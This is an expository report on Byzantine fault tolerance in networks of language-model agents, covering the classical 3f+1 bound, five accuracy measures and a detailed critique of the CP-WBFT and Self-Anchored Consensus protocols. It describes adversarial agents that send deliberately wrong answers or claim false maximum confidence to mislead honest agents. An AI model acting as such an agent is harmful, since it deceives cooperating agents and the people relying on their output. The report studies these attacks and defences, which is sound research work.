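# Measuring Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Networks of Language-Model Agents

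## Byzantine faults, consensus and the five accuracy measures

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of communicating computers to keep producing a usable joint result while some of them fail in arbitrary ways, such as by sending false messages or different messages to different recipients. The idea dates from around 1980, and blockchains and other replicated systems depend on it. More recently, researchers have applied it to groups of language models. In this field, an agent is a language model that answers a question, sends its answer to other agents and may revise it after reading theirs.

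People build groups of language-model agents because several models that criticise one another often do better than one model alone. But the exchange also exposes good agents to the errors of poor ones and the lies of hostile ones. A protocol specifies who sends what to whom, how an agent treats what it receives, and how the group arrives at an output. Researchers commonly use five accuracy measures to judge whether a protocol tolerates faults, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same group on the same questions. The vocabulary of these measures comes from an older theory about machines, in which an honest member could hardly be wrong.

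### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem as a story. Divisions of the Byzantine army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and they must agree on a plan, such as attack or retreat. Some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, but traitors may do anything. The algorithm must bring all loyal generals to the same plan and prevent a small number of traitors from making them adopt a bad one. The same three researchers had already published the problem in an earlier paper, and Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the second paper was to give the problem its new name.

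The generals cannot reliably agree by each sending his opinion to all the others and taking a majority vote, because a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another, so that two loyal generals count different votes. This is a Byzantine fault, a failure in which one faulty part looks different to different observers. It can happen without malice, as when a faulty input unit puts a marginal signal on a shared wire and one processor reads it as 0 and the next as 1.

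Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a commander sending a single order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. This is impossible with three generals if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, in which case Lieutenant 1 has to attack, or the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. But if the commander did send two orders, Lieutenant 2 receives "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. By the same reasoning he must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

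Adding a fourth general solves this problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two correct copies of the order out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they received, so they have the same three values and reach the same majority.

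The general result is that n generals can cope with f traitors if and only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals, so one traitor requires four generals, two require seven and three require ten. If an algorithm let 3f generals tolerate f traitors, three generals could use it to tolerate one traitor by each simulating a third of the 3f generals, but three generals are known to be unable to tolerate a traitor.

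The result assumes that every message arrives as sent, the recipient knows who sent it, a missing message can be detected, and every general can reach every other directly. If the generals can also sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, the limit no longer applies, because a commander who issues two different orders leaves his signature on both. If some pairs of generals cannot talk directly, the network's connectivity must also be greater than 2f (Anand and Pappas, 2026, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*). Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network.

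When n ≥ 3f + 1, some algorithm can bring the honest members to agreement whatever the f faulty members do. Anand and Pappas stress that the bound guarantees only that such an algorithm exists, and an arbitrary way of exchanging and updating answers may fail with far fewer faults than the bound allows. When the condition fails, some adversary can defeat any given algorithm, but a less capable adversary may fail to do so. An experiment in which a group reaches agreement with more faulty members than the bound allows therefore doesn't refute the bound.

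### Agreement, validity and termination

Computer scientists now usually drop the generals and speak of consensus. Each party starts with an input value and at some point outputs a decision that it cannot take back. Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, list the requirements:

- Agreement: the decisions of the honest parties never differ from one another.
- Validity: when every honest party starts from one and the same value, they must settle on it.
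- Termination: every honest party reaches a decision sooner or later.

"Honest" here means only that a party follows the protocol.

A protocol in which every party always outputs "retreat", whatever the inputs, satisfies agreement and termination. Validity rules out such trivial solutions, and it has many versions. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) calls the version above strong validity. Weak validity applies only when every party is honest and all have the same input. Correct-proposal validity requires that some honest party proposed the decided value. External validity requires that the value pass a fixed test, such as a blockchain's rules against spending the same coin twice.

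The one-third limit depends little on which version of validity is chosen. Civit and colleagues studied networks in which messages may be delayed unpredictably until some unknown moment and arrive promptly after it. They proved that if a third or more of the parties may be faulty, an algorithm can meet only trivial validity requirements, meaning those under which some fixed value is always acceptable, regardless of what anyone proposed.

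Except for external validity, these versions tie the decision to what the parties proposed but don't require it to be true. If every honest party proposes the same false value, strong validity requires them to decide on it. This is a serious gap when the question has a right answer, but it is usually harmless for a shared ledger, because the parties mostly need one common order of transactions and several orders would work equally well.

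### What changes when the members are language models

Lamport and colleagues explained that a majority vote makes redundant computers reliable because all the working processors produce the same output if they start from the same input. The hard part was guaranteeing the same input. But two honest language-model agents can receive identical questions and return different answers, because they run on different models or because a model picks its words with some randomness. An honest agent can also be wrong, and several honest agents can be wrong together.

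When each question has one correct answer, researchers can measure whether the agents are right, while the classical theory covered only whether they agreed. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) assumes such questions and marks each agent's reply against an answer key that the agents never see. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), the agents instead have to settle on a number between 0 and 50, and no number is better than another. They succeed if all honest agents end on the same number and one of them held it at the start.

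A language-model agent can follow the protocol honestly and still give a wrong answer, and the word "Byzantine" is now used for both dishonest and unreliable agents. Lee and colleagues apply it to agents that break the protocol and to "faulty" agents, which follow the protocol but give unreliable answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for agents that run on a less capable model. In its tests with commercial models, the "Byzantine" or "malicious" agents run on GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest ones on GPT-4o-mini.

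To avoid the confusion, this report calls an honest agent strong if it runs on a more capable model and weak if it runs on a less capable one. An adversarial agent breaks the protocol or sends wrong answers on purpose. The difference between weak and adversarial agents matters for measurement because a weak agent can improve when it reads good answers, and a protocol may deserve credit for that, whereas nobody expects an adversary to improve.

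### One run of a network

A run begins with every agent answering the question alone. An agent's standalone accuracy is the share of questions it gets right without communication, so it depends on the model and the questions but not on the protocol.

Each agent then sends its current answer to its neighbours, sometimes with a justification or a confidence score. After reading its neighbours' messages, it either revises its answer or keeps it. Protocols differ most at this step. In CP-WBFT, the protocol of Zheng and colleagues, an agent adopts answers from neighbours with higher confidence than its own. In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the protocol of Lee and colleagues, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and drops the lowest.

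A round consists of one exchange and one revision. Lee and colleagues fix the number of rounds at six. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, the agents also vote after each round on whether to stop, and the run ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop. If that hasn't happened after fifty rounds, the run ends and counts as no consensus.

There is no standard way to combine the agents' final answers into one. Lee and colleagues take a majority vote of all agents, including adversaries. Zheng and colleagues choose the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and use the number of supporters only to break ties. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads through groups of five identical agents, uses a majority vote in its densely linked networks and lets one designated agent decide in the others.

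### Topologies

A network's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Most experiments choose from a few common shapes. The table shows how many two-way links each shape needs for seven agents, the group size that both Zheng and Lee use in their main experiments.

| Topology | Who exchanges messages with whom | Links among 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every agent with every other | 21 |
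| Chain | Each agent with the next in line | 6 |
| Cycle | As in a chain, with the two ends joined | 7 |
| Star | A central agent with all others, who reach each other only through it | 6 |
| Star-ring | A star whose outer agents also form a ring | 12 |
| Tree | Each agent with one above it and any below it | 6 |
| Random | Each possible pair with a fixed probability | varies |

*Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks from one agent to another, covers all of these except the random network. Zheng and colleagues add a layered network, with agents in successive tiers. Lee and colleagues apply a stricter criterion, choosing networks that stay connected even when an agent discards several neighbours. The complete network qualifies, as does MERG, a sparser design that reaches the same level of robustness with as few links as possible.

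The shape of a network often determines when its agents update. In a complete network, all agents usually update at once. In the chain used in *Corrupting Ties*, they act one after another, each agent sees only the answer of the one immediately before it, and the last agent's answer becomes the group's answer. An agent's position therefore matters as much as the network's shape. Zheng and colleagues test the star with a "malicious" agent in the centre and again with such agents only at the edge, because everything the outer agents learn passes through the centre.

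In classical theory, more links make a network more reliable, because correct messages arriving by other paths can counter a false one. But language-model agents can also persuade each other, so extra links can help an error spread. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested this on 500 questions that a group of agents had originally answered correctly. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer, then removed links at random until the complete network became a chain. The single error flipped the group's answer most often in the complete network, and the effect was up to 19% smaller in the chain. The experiment tested only one error at a time, so it does not show that a chain copes better with a determined adversary at a critical position.

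### The five measures

Zheng and colleagues report four measures: initial agent accuracy (IAA), final agent accuracy (FAA), the difference between them, which they named Byzantine Fault Tolerance Improvement (BFTI), and round-level accuracy (RA). Lee and colleagues report these four and a fifth, honest-majority success (H-Majority).

A network of n agents answers Q questions. Agent i has standalone accuracy aᵢ(0) and accuracy aᵢ(T) after the last round, T.

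| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initial accuracy (IAA) | [a₁(0) + a₂(0) + … + aₙ(0)] / n |
| Final accuracy (FAA) | [a₁(T) + a₂(T) + … + aₙ(T)] / n |
| Gain (BFTI) | FAA − IAA |
| Round-level accuracy (RA) | number of questions on which the group's output is right / Q |
| Honest-majority success (H-Majority) | number of questions on which a vote among the honest agents alone, after round T, is right / Q |

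The gain is a difference in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 points. Because it measures change, the gain is zero for any group whose accuracy stays the same, whether that accuracy is high or low.

The name "round-level accuracy" (RA) is misleading. Zheng and colleagues treat each question as one round of consensus, so RA measures accuracy per question, not per exchange within a run. A larger problem is that the formula does not specify how to choose the final answer. Two systems could both have an RA of 80% when one uses a vote and the other uses the highest average confidence, so the same score can describe different procedures.

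H-Majority leaves the adversaries out of the vote, which requires knowing who they are, and the agents in the network do not know this. A researcher can use the measure to see what state the honest agents are in at the end, but a user of the network could not obtain that vote as an answer.

The first three measures average over agents, and the last two count questions. How often a vote is right depends on how often each agent is right, but also on whether the agents fail on the same questions and whether they then give the same wrong answer.

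### The measures on an invented network

The following example uses an invented network of seven agents, with round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Communication makes the strong agents less accurate and the weak agents more accurate, and the adversaries give wrong answers throughout.

| Invented group | Agents | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
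| Weak | 2 | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Adversarial | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The averages over all seven agents are

IAA = (3 × 80 + 2 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 7 = 300 / 7 = 42.9%

FAA = (3 × 70 + 2 × 60 + 2 × 0) / 7 = 330 / 7 = 47.1%

BFTI = 330 / 7 − 300 / 7 = 30 / 7 = +4.3 points.

By this measure the protocol helped, but each strong agent now gets one question in ten wrong that it would have got right by itself. Someone who had consulted a strong agent directly would have been better off without the network. The gain is positive because the strong agents contribute 3 × (−10) = −30 and the weak agents contribute 2 × 30 = +60. The total can be positive even when the best agents lose a lot of accuracy, as long as the others gain enough.

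RA and H-Majority cannot be calculated from this table because they require the answers to individual questions. For example, one problem in the set that Lee and colleagues used is to find the number of even positive divisors of 252. The right answer is 12, but anyone who overlooks the word "even" could easily answer 18, the total number of divisors. Suppose that after the last round the three strong agents answer 12, while the two weak agents and the two adversaries send 18.

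A vote of all seven agents gives 18 by four to three, so the question counts as a failure for RA. But a vote of the five honest agents gives 12 by three to two, so it counts as a success for H-Majority. The adversaries did not need to change any honest answers to cause this difference, because two honest agents had already chosen 18 by mistake. If the adversaries had sent some other wrong number, the seven votes would have split three, two and two, and 12 would have won under any rule that picks the largest group.

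Under the confidence rule of Zheng and colleagues, the outcome depends on the agents' reported confidence, which a vote ignores. If the strong agents report a confidence of 0.9, the weak agents 0.7 and the adversaries 1.0, the supporters of 18 average (0.7 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.85, and 12 wins although fewer agents back it. If the weak agents also report 0.9, the average for 18 rises to 0.95 and 12 loses. In a star network where the central agent decides for everyone, the result depends entirely on which agent is in the centre.

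The classical requirements do not determine whether the agents should choose 12 or 18. Seven agents, two of them adversaries, meet the bound exactly, since 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, so an algorithm exists that brings the five honest agents to one common value whatever the adversaries do. If the agents begin with the answers above, the honest agents start from different values, and strong validity does not restrict the decision. Even correct-proposal validity would accept 18, because two honest agents proposed it. All five honest agents could therefore settle on 18, which is wrong, and still satisfy agreement, validity and termination.

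Counting the weak agents as Byzantine would bring the number of faulty members to four. The bound would then require thirteen agents, so the guarantee would still not hold.

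## The case for measuring the gain over initial accuracy

The 3f + 1 bound comes from counting, because a processor in a classical network cannot judge whether a message is true. It can only compare copies and apply a rule. A language model that receives "18" as the answer to a maths problem can work through the problem again and reject the message. Zheng and colleagues argue from this difference that a network whose agents can recognise bad messages may reach right answers with far more than a third of its members at fault, and that researchers should therefore measure how much the exchange raises the members' accuracy above its initial level. Their paper first appeared in November 2025, and AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, published it in March 2026.

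Initial accuracy should be subtracted because final accuracy mixes the ability of the models with the effect of the protocol. In one set of runs, Zheng and colleagues put the same two commercial models and the same ten maths problems on seven networks, and the agents' initial accuracy ranged from 58.57% to 70%. The protocol could not have caused this spread, because no agent had yet read a message. The researchers attribute similar variation in their pilot to randomness in the models' replies. Subtracting initial accuracy avoids attributing these starting differences to the protocol. It also shows when exchanging messages has almost no effect. In one star network, the agents began with 67.14% of their answers right and ended with 68.57%.

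Averaging over agents also makes sense if nothing collects their answers centrally. Each agent may then act on its own answer, so a single joint output would poorly describe the network's results.

### Evidence that models can doubt a message

Independent experiments give the premise some support. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with one right answer. Each model saw replies from seven peers, all giving the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to that one in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when prompted to reason step by step. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time, although Asch only asked them to compare the lengths of lines.

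Not all of this resistance comes from checking the answer. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green", the rate fell from 13.3% to 4.2%, although the peers' answers were the same. A peer with the right answer did not reliably help either. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the one correct peer to the other group, the rate rose to 21.4%. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects, but without it they are a problem for any protocol that has to spread a right answer from one agent to many.

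*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three honest agents, some of which had read a false passage about the question. It compared debate with a majority vote over three separate replies, with the same number of misled agents in each. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate was up to 24 percentage points more accurate than the vote, though one of the three models benefited only on some tasks. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25–28% of the corresponding loss. True information therefore spread more than false information, as the argument for measuring the gain requires, and debate helped most when most agents were misled.

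With only one misled agent in three, debate was no better than the vote, and on moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse. Becker and colleagues also ran groups of five, in which only 10–36% of the misled agents that started wrong ended with the right answer. Well-informed majorities won mainly by outvoting the misled agents. An exchange can therefore produce the right output while most of the members who started wrong stay wrong. Measuring the gain would reveal this, unlike measuring the group's output.

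### The pilot experiment

Before designing their protocol, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot in which agents read their neighbours' answers and revised their own without any confidence scores. Each network had seven agents, and each task had ten questions. The maths questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The safety questions came from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The strong agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the weak ones on GPT-3.5-turbo, and there were no adversaries.

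The researchers varied the number of weak agents from one to six. The following results are for one strong agent and six weak ones.

| Network | Maths: accuracy before and after | Maths: RA | Safety: accuracy before and after | Safety: RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 62.86% → 68.57% | 70% | 22.86% → 45.71% | 20% |
| Tree | 67.14% → 75.71% | 70% | 32.86% → 44.29% | 30% |
| Complete | 62.86% → 81.43% | 90% | 27.14% → 74.29% | 80% |
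| Random | 70.00% → 74.29% | 80% | 30.00% → 51.43% | 30% |
| Layered | 68.57% → 71.43% | 70% | 32.86% → 62.86% | 90% |
| Star, weak agent in the centre | 71.43% → 74.29% | 80% | 22.86% → 34.29% | 10% |
| Star, strong agent in the centre | 64.29% → 87.14% | 90% | 34.29% → 94.29% | 90% |

Accuracy rose in all fourteen settings. The smallest gain was 2.86 percentage points, or two replies out of seventy, and the largest was 60 percentage points.

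For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran "traditional" agents, whose answers they supplied directly. These agents had an accuracy of 71.4% before and after the exchange (57.1% in the complete network), so their gain was zero in every network. Their RA was always 100%. On the published figures, the language models therefore do better than the traditional agents on gain but worse on RA.

However, the table compares networks with six malicious language-model agents with networks that have two malicious traditional agents, or three in the complete network. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models tolerate more faults, because the RA of traditional agents falls to zero beyond two or three malicious members.

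The faulty agents also differ in how often they were wrong. The accuracy of the traditional agents equals the share of honest members, five or four out of seven, so their malicious members were always wrong. The weak language models, however, were often right. In the chain, 62.86% of the seventy maths replies, or 44, were right. Even if the strong agent got all ten problems right, the six weak agents must have got 34 of their 60 replies right, or 57%. The same calculation gives minimums of 57% to 67% for the other networks. Most of the network may therefore have been right from the start on many of the maths problems.

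The safety questions were a harder test. Weak agents that were right on only 10% to 23% of these questions could have produced the initial figures, yet in the complete network the number of right replies rose from 19 to 52 out of 70. This is the pilot's best evidence that exchange between agents can improve a group that is mostly wrong at first. It is weaker evidence of scepticism, because all ten questions were harmless and the right response was an ordinary helpful answer. A weak agent that had refused at first may only have needed to see a neighbour answer. An agent that copies a good answer adds as much to the gain as one that examines a bad answer and rejects it.

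### How CP-WBFT works

Zheng and colleagues designed CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) to use the models' judgement of their own answers. The protocol attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every answer. It obtains this number in one of two ways.

In the prompt-level probe, the model is prompted to give an answer followed by its confidence in it. The prompt describes five confidence bands, from "very uncertain" below 0.2 to "very high confidence" above 0.8. This works with any commercial model. On the safety questions, the model instead rates whether it *should* answer, so a low number means it judges the question harmful. High confidence on that task is therefore a judgement about the question and only indirectly about the quality of the reply.

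The hidden-level probe reads the confidence from inside the model, which requires access to its parameters. While a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. These lists are the hidden states, and in the models used here each has 4,096 numbers. The probe works as follows:

1. It takes the hidden states of one layer and averages them over all the tokens of the answer.
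2. It compresses the average to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and rescales them.
3. It computes the confidence as σ(w · z + b), where z is the list of 256 numbers, w and b are weights learned from examples of right and wrong answers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Averaging over the whole answer worked better than using a single token. On GSM8K, the probe for LLaMA 3.1 correctly judged whether an answer was right for 85.29% of test answers, against 71.27% for a version that used only the last token of the question. On XSTest, the probe's accuracy was 95.24%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because in the appendix the researchers rank the versions by test accuracy and also use it to decide when to stop training. For CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions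 about everyday knowledge, they replaced the formula in step 3 with a small neural network, whose best accuracy was 78.05%.

Once each answer has a confidence, each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour more confident than itself. The network then outputs the answer with the highest average confidence, even if few agents support it.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, gives an example from the experiments with hidden-level probes. Dasha pays for nine carnival rides at two tickets each and $2 a ticket, and David buys a $30 bracelet that covers all nine. The question is how much David saves, and the correct answer is 36 − 30 = 6. Six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The network outputs 6 because that answer has the higher average confidence.

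### Gains from +85.71 to −12.86

In the main experiment, each network again had one strong agent and six weak ones. The prompt-level runs used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, as in the pilot. The hidden-level runs used LLaMA 3.1 as the strong model and LLaMA 3 as the weak one, both with eight billion parameters. Gains are in percentage points.

| Network | Prompt-level, maths: gain (RA) | Prompt-level, safety: gain (RA) | Hidden-level, both tasks: gain (RA) |
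|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +20.00 (90%) | +4.29 (30%) | +85.71 (100%) |
| Star, strong agent in the centre | +38.57 (100%) | +21.43 (30%) | +85.71 (100%) |
| Random | +27.14 (100%) | −1.43 (30%) | +42.86 (100%) |
| Layered | +12.86 (90%) | +5.71 (30%) | +42.86 (100%) |
| Tree | +14.29 (100%) | −11.43 (20%) | +42.86 (100%) |
| Chain | +11.43 (100%) | 0.00 (40%) | +28.57 (100%) |
| Star, weak agent in the centre | +1.43 (90%) | −12.86 (20%) | +14.29 (100%) |

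With the prompt-level probe, the agents gained accuracy on maths in every network. On the safety questions they lost accuracy in three networks and stayed level in one. The worst case was the star with a weak agent in the centre, where correct replies fell from 12 to 3 out of 70. One confident wrong agent in the centre of a star can overwrite the answers of all the others. This result is a fair argument for measuring the gain, because an RA of 20% is poor, but only the gain shows that the exchange made the agents worse.

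Zheng and colleagues call the hidden-level version dominant, and its results look far better partly because its agents started with lower accuracy. A gain cannot exceed 100 minus initial accuracy, and the hidden-level agents began at 14.29%, so the most they could gain was 85.71 points. In the star with a strong centre, both versions of the protocol brought every agent to the right answer on every maths problem. The hidden-level version gained 85.71 points, while the other gained 38.57 because its agents began at 61.43%.

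On maths, the version with the larger gain had the lower final accuracy in all the remaining networks except the complete one. In the random network, for example, the hidden-level agents gained 42.86 points and ended at 57.14%, while the prompt-level agents gained 27.14 points and ended at 91.43%. On the safety questions, the hidden-level version had both the larger gain and the higher final accuracy in every network. The models and questions also differed, so the table is not enough to determine which probe is better.

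### What produces the +85.71

The hidden-level figures are the same to two decimal places for maths and for safety, and Zheng and colleagues report the same seven values for CommonsenseQA. They take the match as a sign that the probe works regardless of the task. A simpler explanation is that the match comes from the network's layout.

The initial accuracy is always 14.29%, or 1/7, which probably means that on each question the strong agent was right and all six weak agents were wrong. The weak agents were copies of one model with the same settings, so they would give the same wrong answer with the same low confidence, as they did in the carnival example. If the strong agent was also the most confident on every question, each of its neighbours would adopt the right answer when the agents compared confidences. The other weak agents would see only neighbours as wrong and as unsure as themselves,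 so they would keep their answers.

If the strong agent has d neighbours in a network of n agents, then 1 + d agents end up right:

FAA = (1 + d) / n

BFTI = (1 + d) / n − 1 / n = d / n

The gain equals the strong agent's number of neighbours divided by the size of the network. In the complete network the strong agent has six neighbours, so the gain is 6/7, or 85.71%. At the edge of a star it has one, so the gain is 1/7, or 14.29%. Zheng and colleagues do not state this formula, which is inferred from the published figures.

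The formula can be tested against their appendix, which reports the same experiment with fifteen agents, fourteen of them weak. In its hidden-level runs, initial accuracy is always 1/15, or 6.67%. For three of the shapes, the shape and the strong agent's position determine the number of neighbours, so the formula gives a definite prediction.

| Network | Predicted FAA, 7 agents | Published | Predicted FAA, 15 agents | Published |
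|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7/7 = 100% | 100% | 15/15 = 100% | 100% |
| Star, strong agent in the centre | 7/7 = 100% | 100% | 15/15 = 100% | 100% |
| Star, strong agent at the edge | 2/7 = 28.57% | 28.57% | 2/15 = 13.33% | 13.33% |
| Chain, strong agent at an end | 2/7 = 28.57% | | 2/15 = 13.33% | 13.33% |
| Chain, strong agent elsewhere | 3/7 = 42.86% | 42.86% | 3/15 = 20.00% | |

Every published value fits if the strong agent was inside the smaller chain and at the end of the longer one. According to a note in the appendix, some differences in final accuracy are due to the positions in which the nodes were generated, which supports this explanation.

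The other shapes are a weaker test, because the number of links depends on details that the tables leave out. With seven agents, the tree, layered and random networks all end at 4/7, which means the strong agent has three neighbours. That is plausible for a tree with two branches per agent, where an agent in the middle tier has one neighbour above and two below. With fifteen agents, the random network ends at 5/15 on both tasks. The tree ends at 4/15 on maths and 6/15 on safety, and the layered network at 6/15 on maths and 4/15 on safety. The strong agent may have changed position between the tasks. A labelling error is also possible, because the numbers appear in the same order in both halves of the table but the labels "tree" and "layered" are swapped. All the fifteen-agent values are whole fifteenths, as the formula requires, but any account in which the same agents are right on every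 question would also produce whole fifteenths.

The formula also assumes only one exchange, and Zheng and colleagues do treat each problem as a single round of consensus. If agents adopted the confidence along with the answer and then compared again, the right answer would spread one link further each time until it reached everyone, and the gain would be +85.71 in every network of seven. The differences between the hidden-level rows therefore reflect how many agents a message from one particular agent can reach in one step. They don't show whether agents in a chain are less sceptical than agents in a complete network.

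The prompt-level runs do not follow the formula, because the weak agents in them were often right and the strong agent was not always the most confident. But they show signs of the same mechanism. In a complete network of seven agents, every agent sees every confidence, so all seven should adopt the protocol's answer, and final accuracy should equal RA. The two are equal on all three tasks, at 90%, 30% and 50%.

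### Selection of the questions

An initial accuracy of exactly 1/7 on three unrelated tasks would be a remarkable coincidence in a random sample of questions, but Zheng and colleagues write that they chose the ten questions for each task to create clear gaps between the strong and the weak model. The hidden-level runs used a different set of questions from the pilot and the prompt-level runs because, according to the appendix, a model running on the researchers' own machines makes the same mistakes each time. The caption above the CommonsenseQA questions gives the selection criterion as "LLaMA 3.1 correct, LLaMA 3 incorrect".

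Choosing questions this way is reasonable for demonstrating that a right answer can spread through a network, since that requires questions that some agents get right and others get wrong. But it fixes the initial accuracy at 1/7, and therefore the maximum gain. It also excludes every question that the weak model gets right and the strong model gets wrong. Adopting the strong agent's answer on those questions would lower the average accuracy, so including some of them would reduce the gain from the same protocol.

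The selection also makes it hard to tell what the probe detected. LLaMA 3.1 was right on every question and LLaMA 3 was wrong on every one, so the published table could be produced either by a probe that detects right answers or by a pair of probes that happened to give LLaMA 3.1 higher scores whatever it answered.

The CommonsenseQA results give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The appendix reports the chance that each probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. For the most accurate probes, this was 0.67 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.71 for LLaMA 3, while guessing would give 0.5. If comparisons between the two models were right about 70% of the time, the chance of getting all ten questions right would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The ten questions may have been easy for the probes. A set that included questions on which only LLaMA 3 was right would distinguish between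 these explanations.

### How RA can be 100% when most agents are wrong

In the star with a weak agent in the centre, the hidden-level agents finish with an accuracy of 28.57%, or two right agents in seven, and an RA of 100%. A majority vote could not produce this result on the safety task, where the answer key has only two labels, safe and unsafe. If two agents choose the right label, the other five must choose the wrong one, which then wins the vote.

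With two labels, a majority of seven agents is right only if at least four of them are right. For the majority to be right on all ten questions, the network needs at least 40 right replies out of 70, a final accuracy of 57.14%, however the right replies are spread over the questions. The star has only 20 and the chain only 30 (42.86%), so the reported RA must come from the rule that selects the highest average confidence. In the network of fifteen, the same rule gives an RA of 100% with only two agents right.

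On the chosen questions, RA in the hidden-level runs depends on whether the most confident agent is right, which is why it is 100% in every row, whatever the shape of the network. The exchange is not needed to reach that score. In the carnival example, Zheng and colleagues compute the averages while six agents still back 18, before any of them has adopted the better answer, and 6 already wins by 0.656 to 0.005. RA therefore reflects the selection rule, which finds the right answer among the seven agents' answers, and the gain reflects the adoption rule, which leads some of the other agents to switch to it.

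CP-WBFT relies on agents reporting their confidence honestly. An agent that lies about its answer can also lie about its confidence, and when Lee and colleagues later had adversaries claim a confidence of 1.0, CP-WBFT lost accuracy in every network. The hidden-level runs of Zheng and colleagues could not have revealed such a loss in their one strong agent, because it began with every answer right, was always the most confident, and so never had a reason to change its answer. The entire gain of +85.71 came from the six weak agents.

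## The case for measuring whether honest agents keep their ability

Unlike the strong agent behind the +85.71, the agents that Lee and colleagues start from have something to lose. In a May 2026 paper, since revised, they ask whether a network can contain bad influence "so that honest agents preserve their base capability". On this view, a protocol's first priority is to make sure that honest agents end no worse than they began, and its second is to raise their accuracy.

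The baseline is what an agent could do alone, because the owner of a strong agent can always disconnect it and use its standalone answer. If the agent answers worse after reading other agents' messages, its owner has suffered an avoidable loss, and an improvement in somebody else's weak agent does not make up for it. This matters most in a network without a centre, the kind that Lee and colleagues study, where each agent's last answer is its output.

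Containment alone is a weak requirement. Agents can meet it by ignoring every message, just as generals can always agree by always retreating. Lee and colleagues therefore aim both for strong agents to withstand bad messages and for the exchange to help all honest agents, including the weak ones, move towards the right answer.

### Strong, weak and adversarial agents

The two goals require a division of the agents into three kinds.

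| Name in the paper | Name used here | Follows the protocol | Honest | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faulty | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | No | No | Yes |

Weak agents count as both honest and Byzantine. Strong agents need protection from weak ones, but Lee and colleagues describe weak agents as only temporarily Byzantine, because the exchange may correct their answers. A strong agent that receives a wrong answer cannot tell whether the sender made a mistake or lied, so the protocol has to treat both cases the same way.

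In the experiments, the label depends on the model and stays fixed for the whole run. GPT-4o-mini is labeled "reliable" on the MATH problems even though it gets about one in five wrong when working alone.

### Why one gain is not enough

Besides the five measures, Lee and colleagues report separate accuracy figures for the strong and weak agents before and after the exchange. One of their runs shows why these are needed. On a set of maths problems, CP-WBFT had a gain of −8.7 points. The strong agents fell from 79% to 48% and the weak ones rose from 25% to 58%, so the strong agents ended up less accurate than the weak ones. The gain alone would suggest a modest loss spread over the group.

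Lee and colleagues add H-Majority because their version of RA is a vote of all agents. No protocol can make an adversary vote for the right answer, so that vote may fail because of the adversaries' own ballots even when every honest agent has resisted them. H-Majority removes this effect by counting only the honest agents' votes, and Lee and colleagues call it the natural criterion of success when some agents are hostile.

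In their main runs with commercial models, the two votes differ by at most six percentage points, probably because their adversary sends an answer to a different question, which will seldom match an honest agent's wrong answer. H-Majority would matter more if the adversaries all gave the honest agents' most common wrong answer.

H-Majority also cannot replace the figures for each group. Suppose four strong agents each drop from 100% to 75% accuracy, but no two fail on the same question. Three of the four are still right on every question, so their majority vote remains perfect and does not reflect the drop.

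### How Self-Anchored Consensus works

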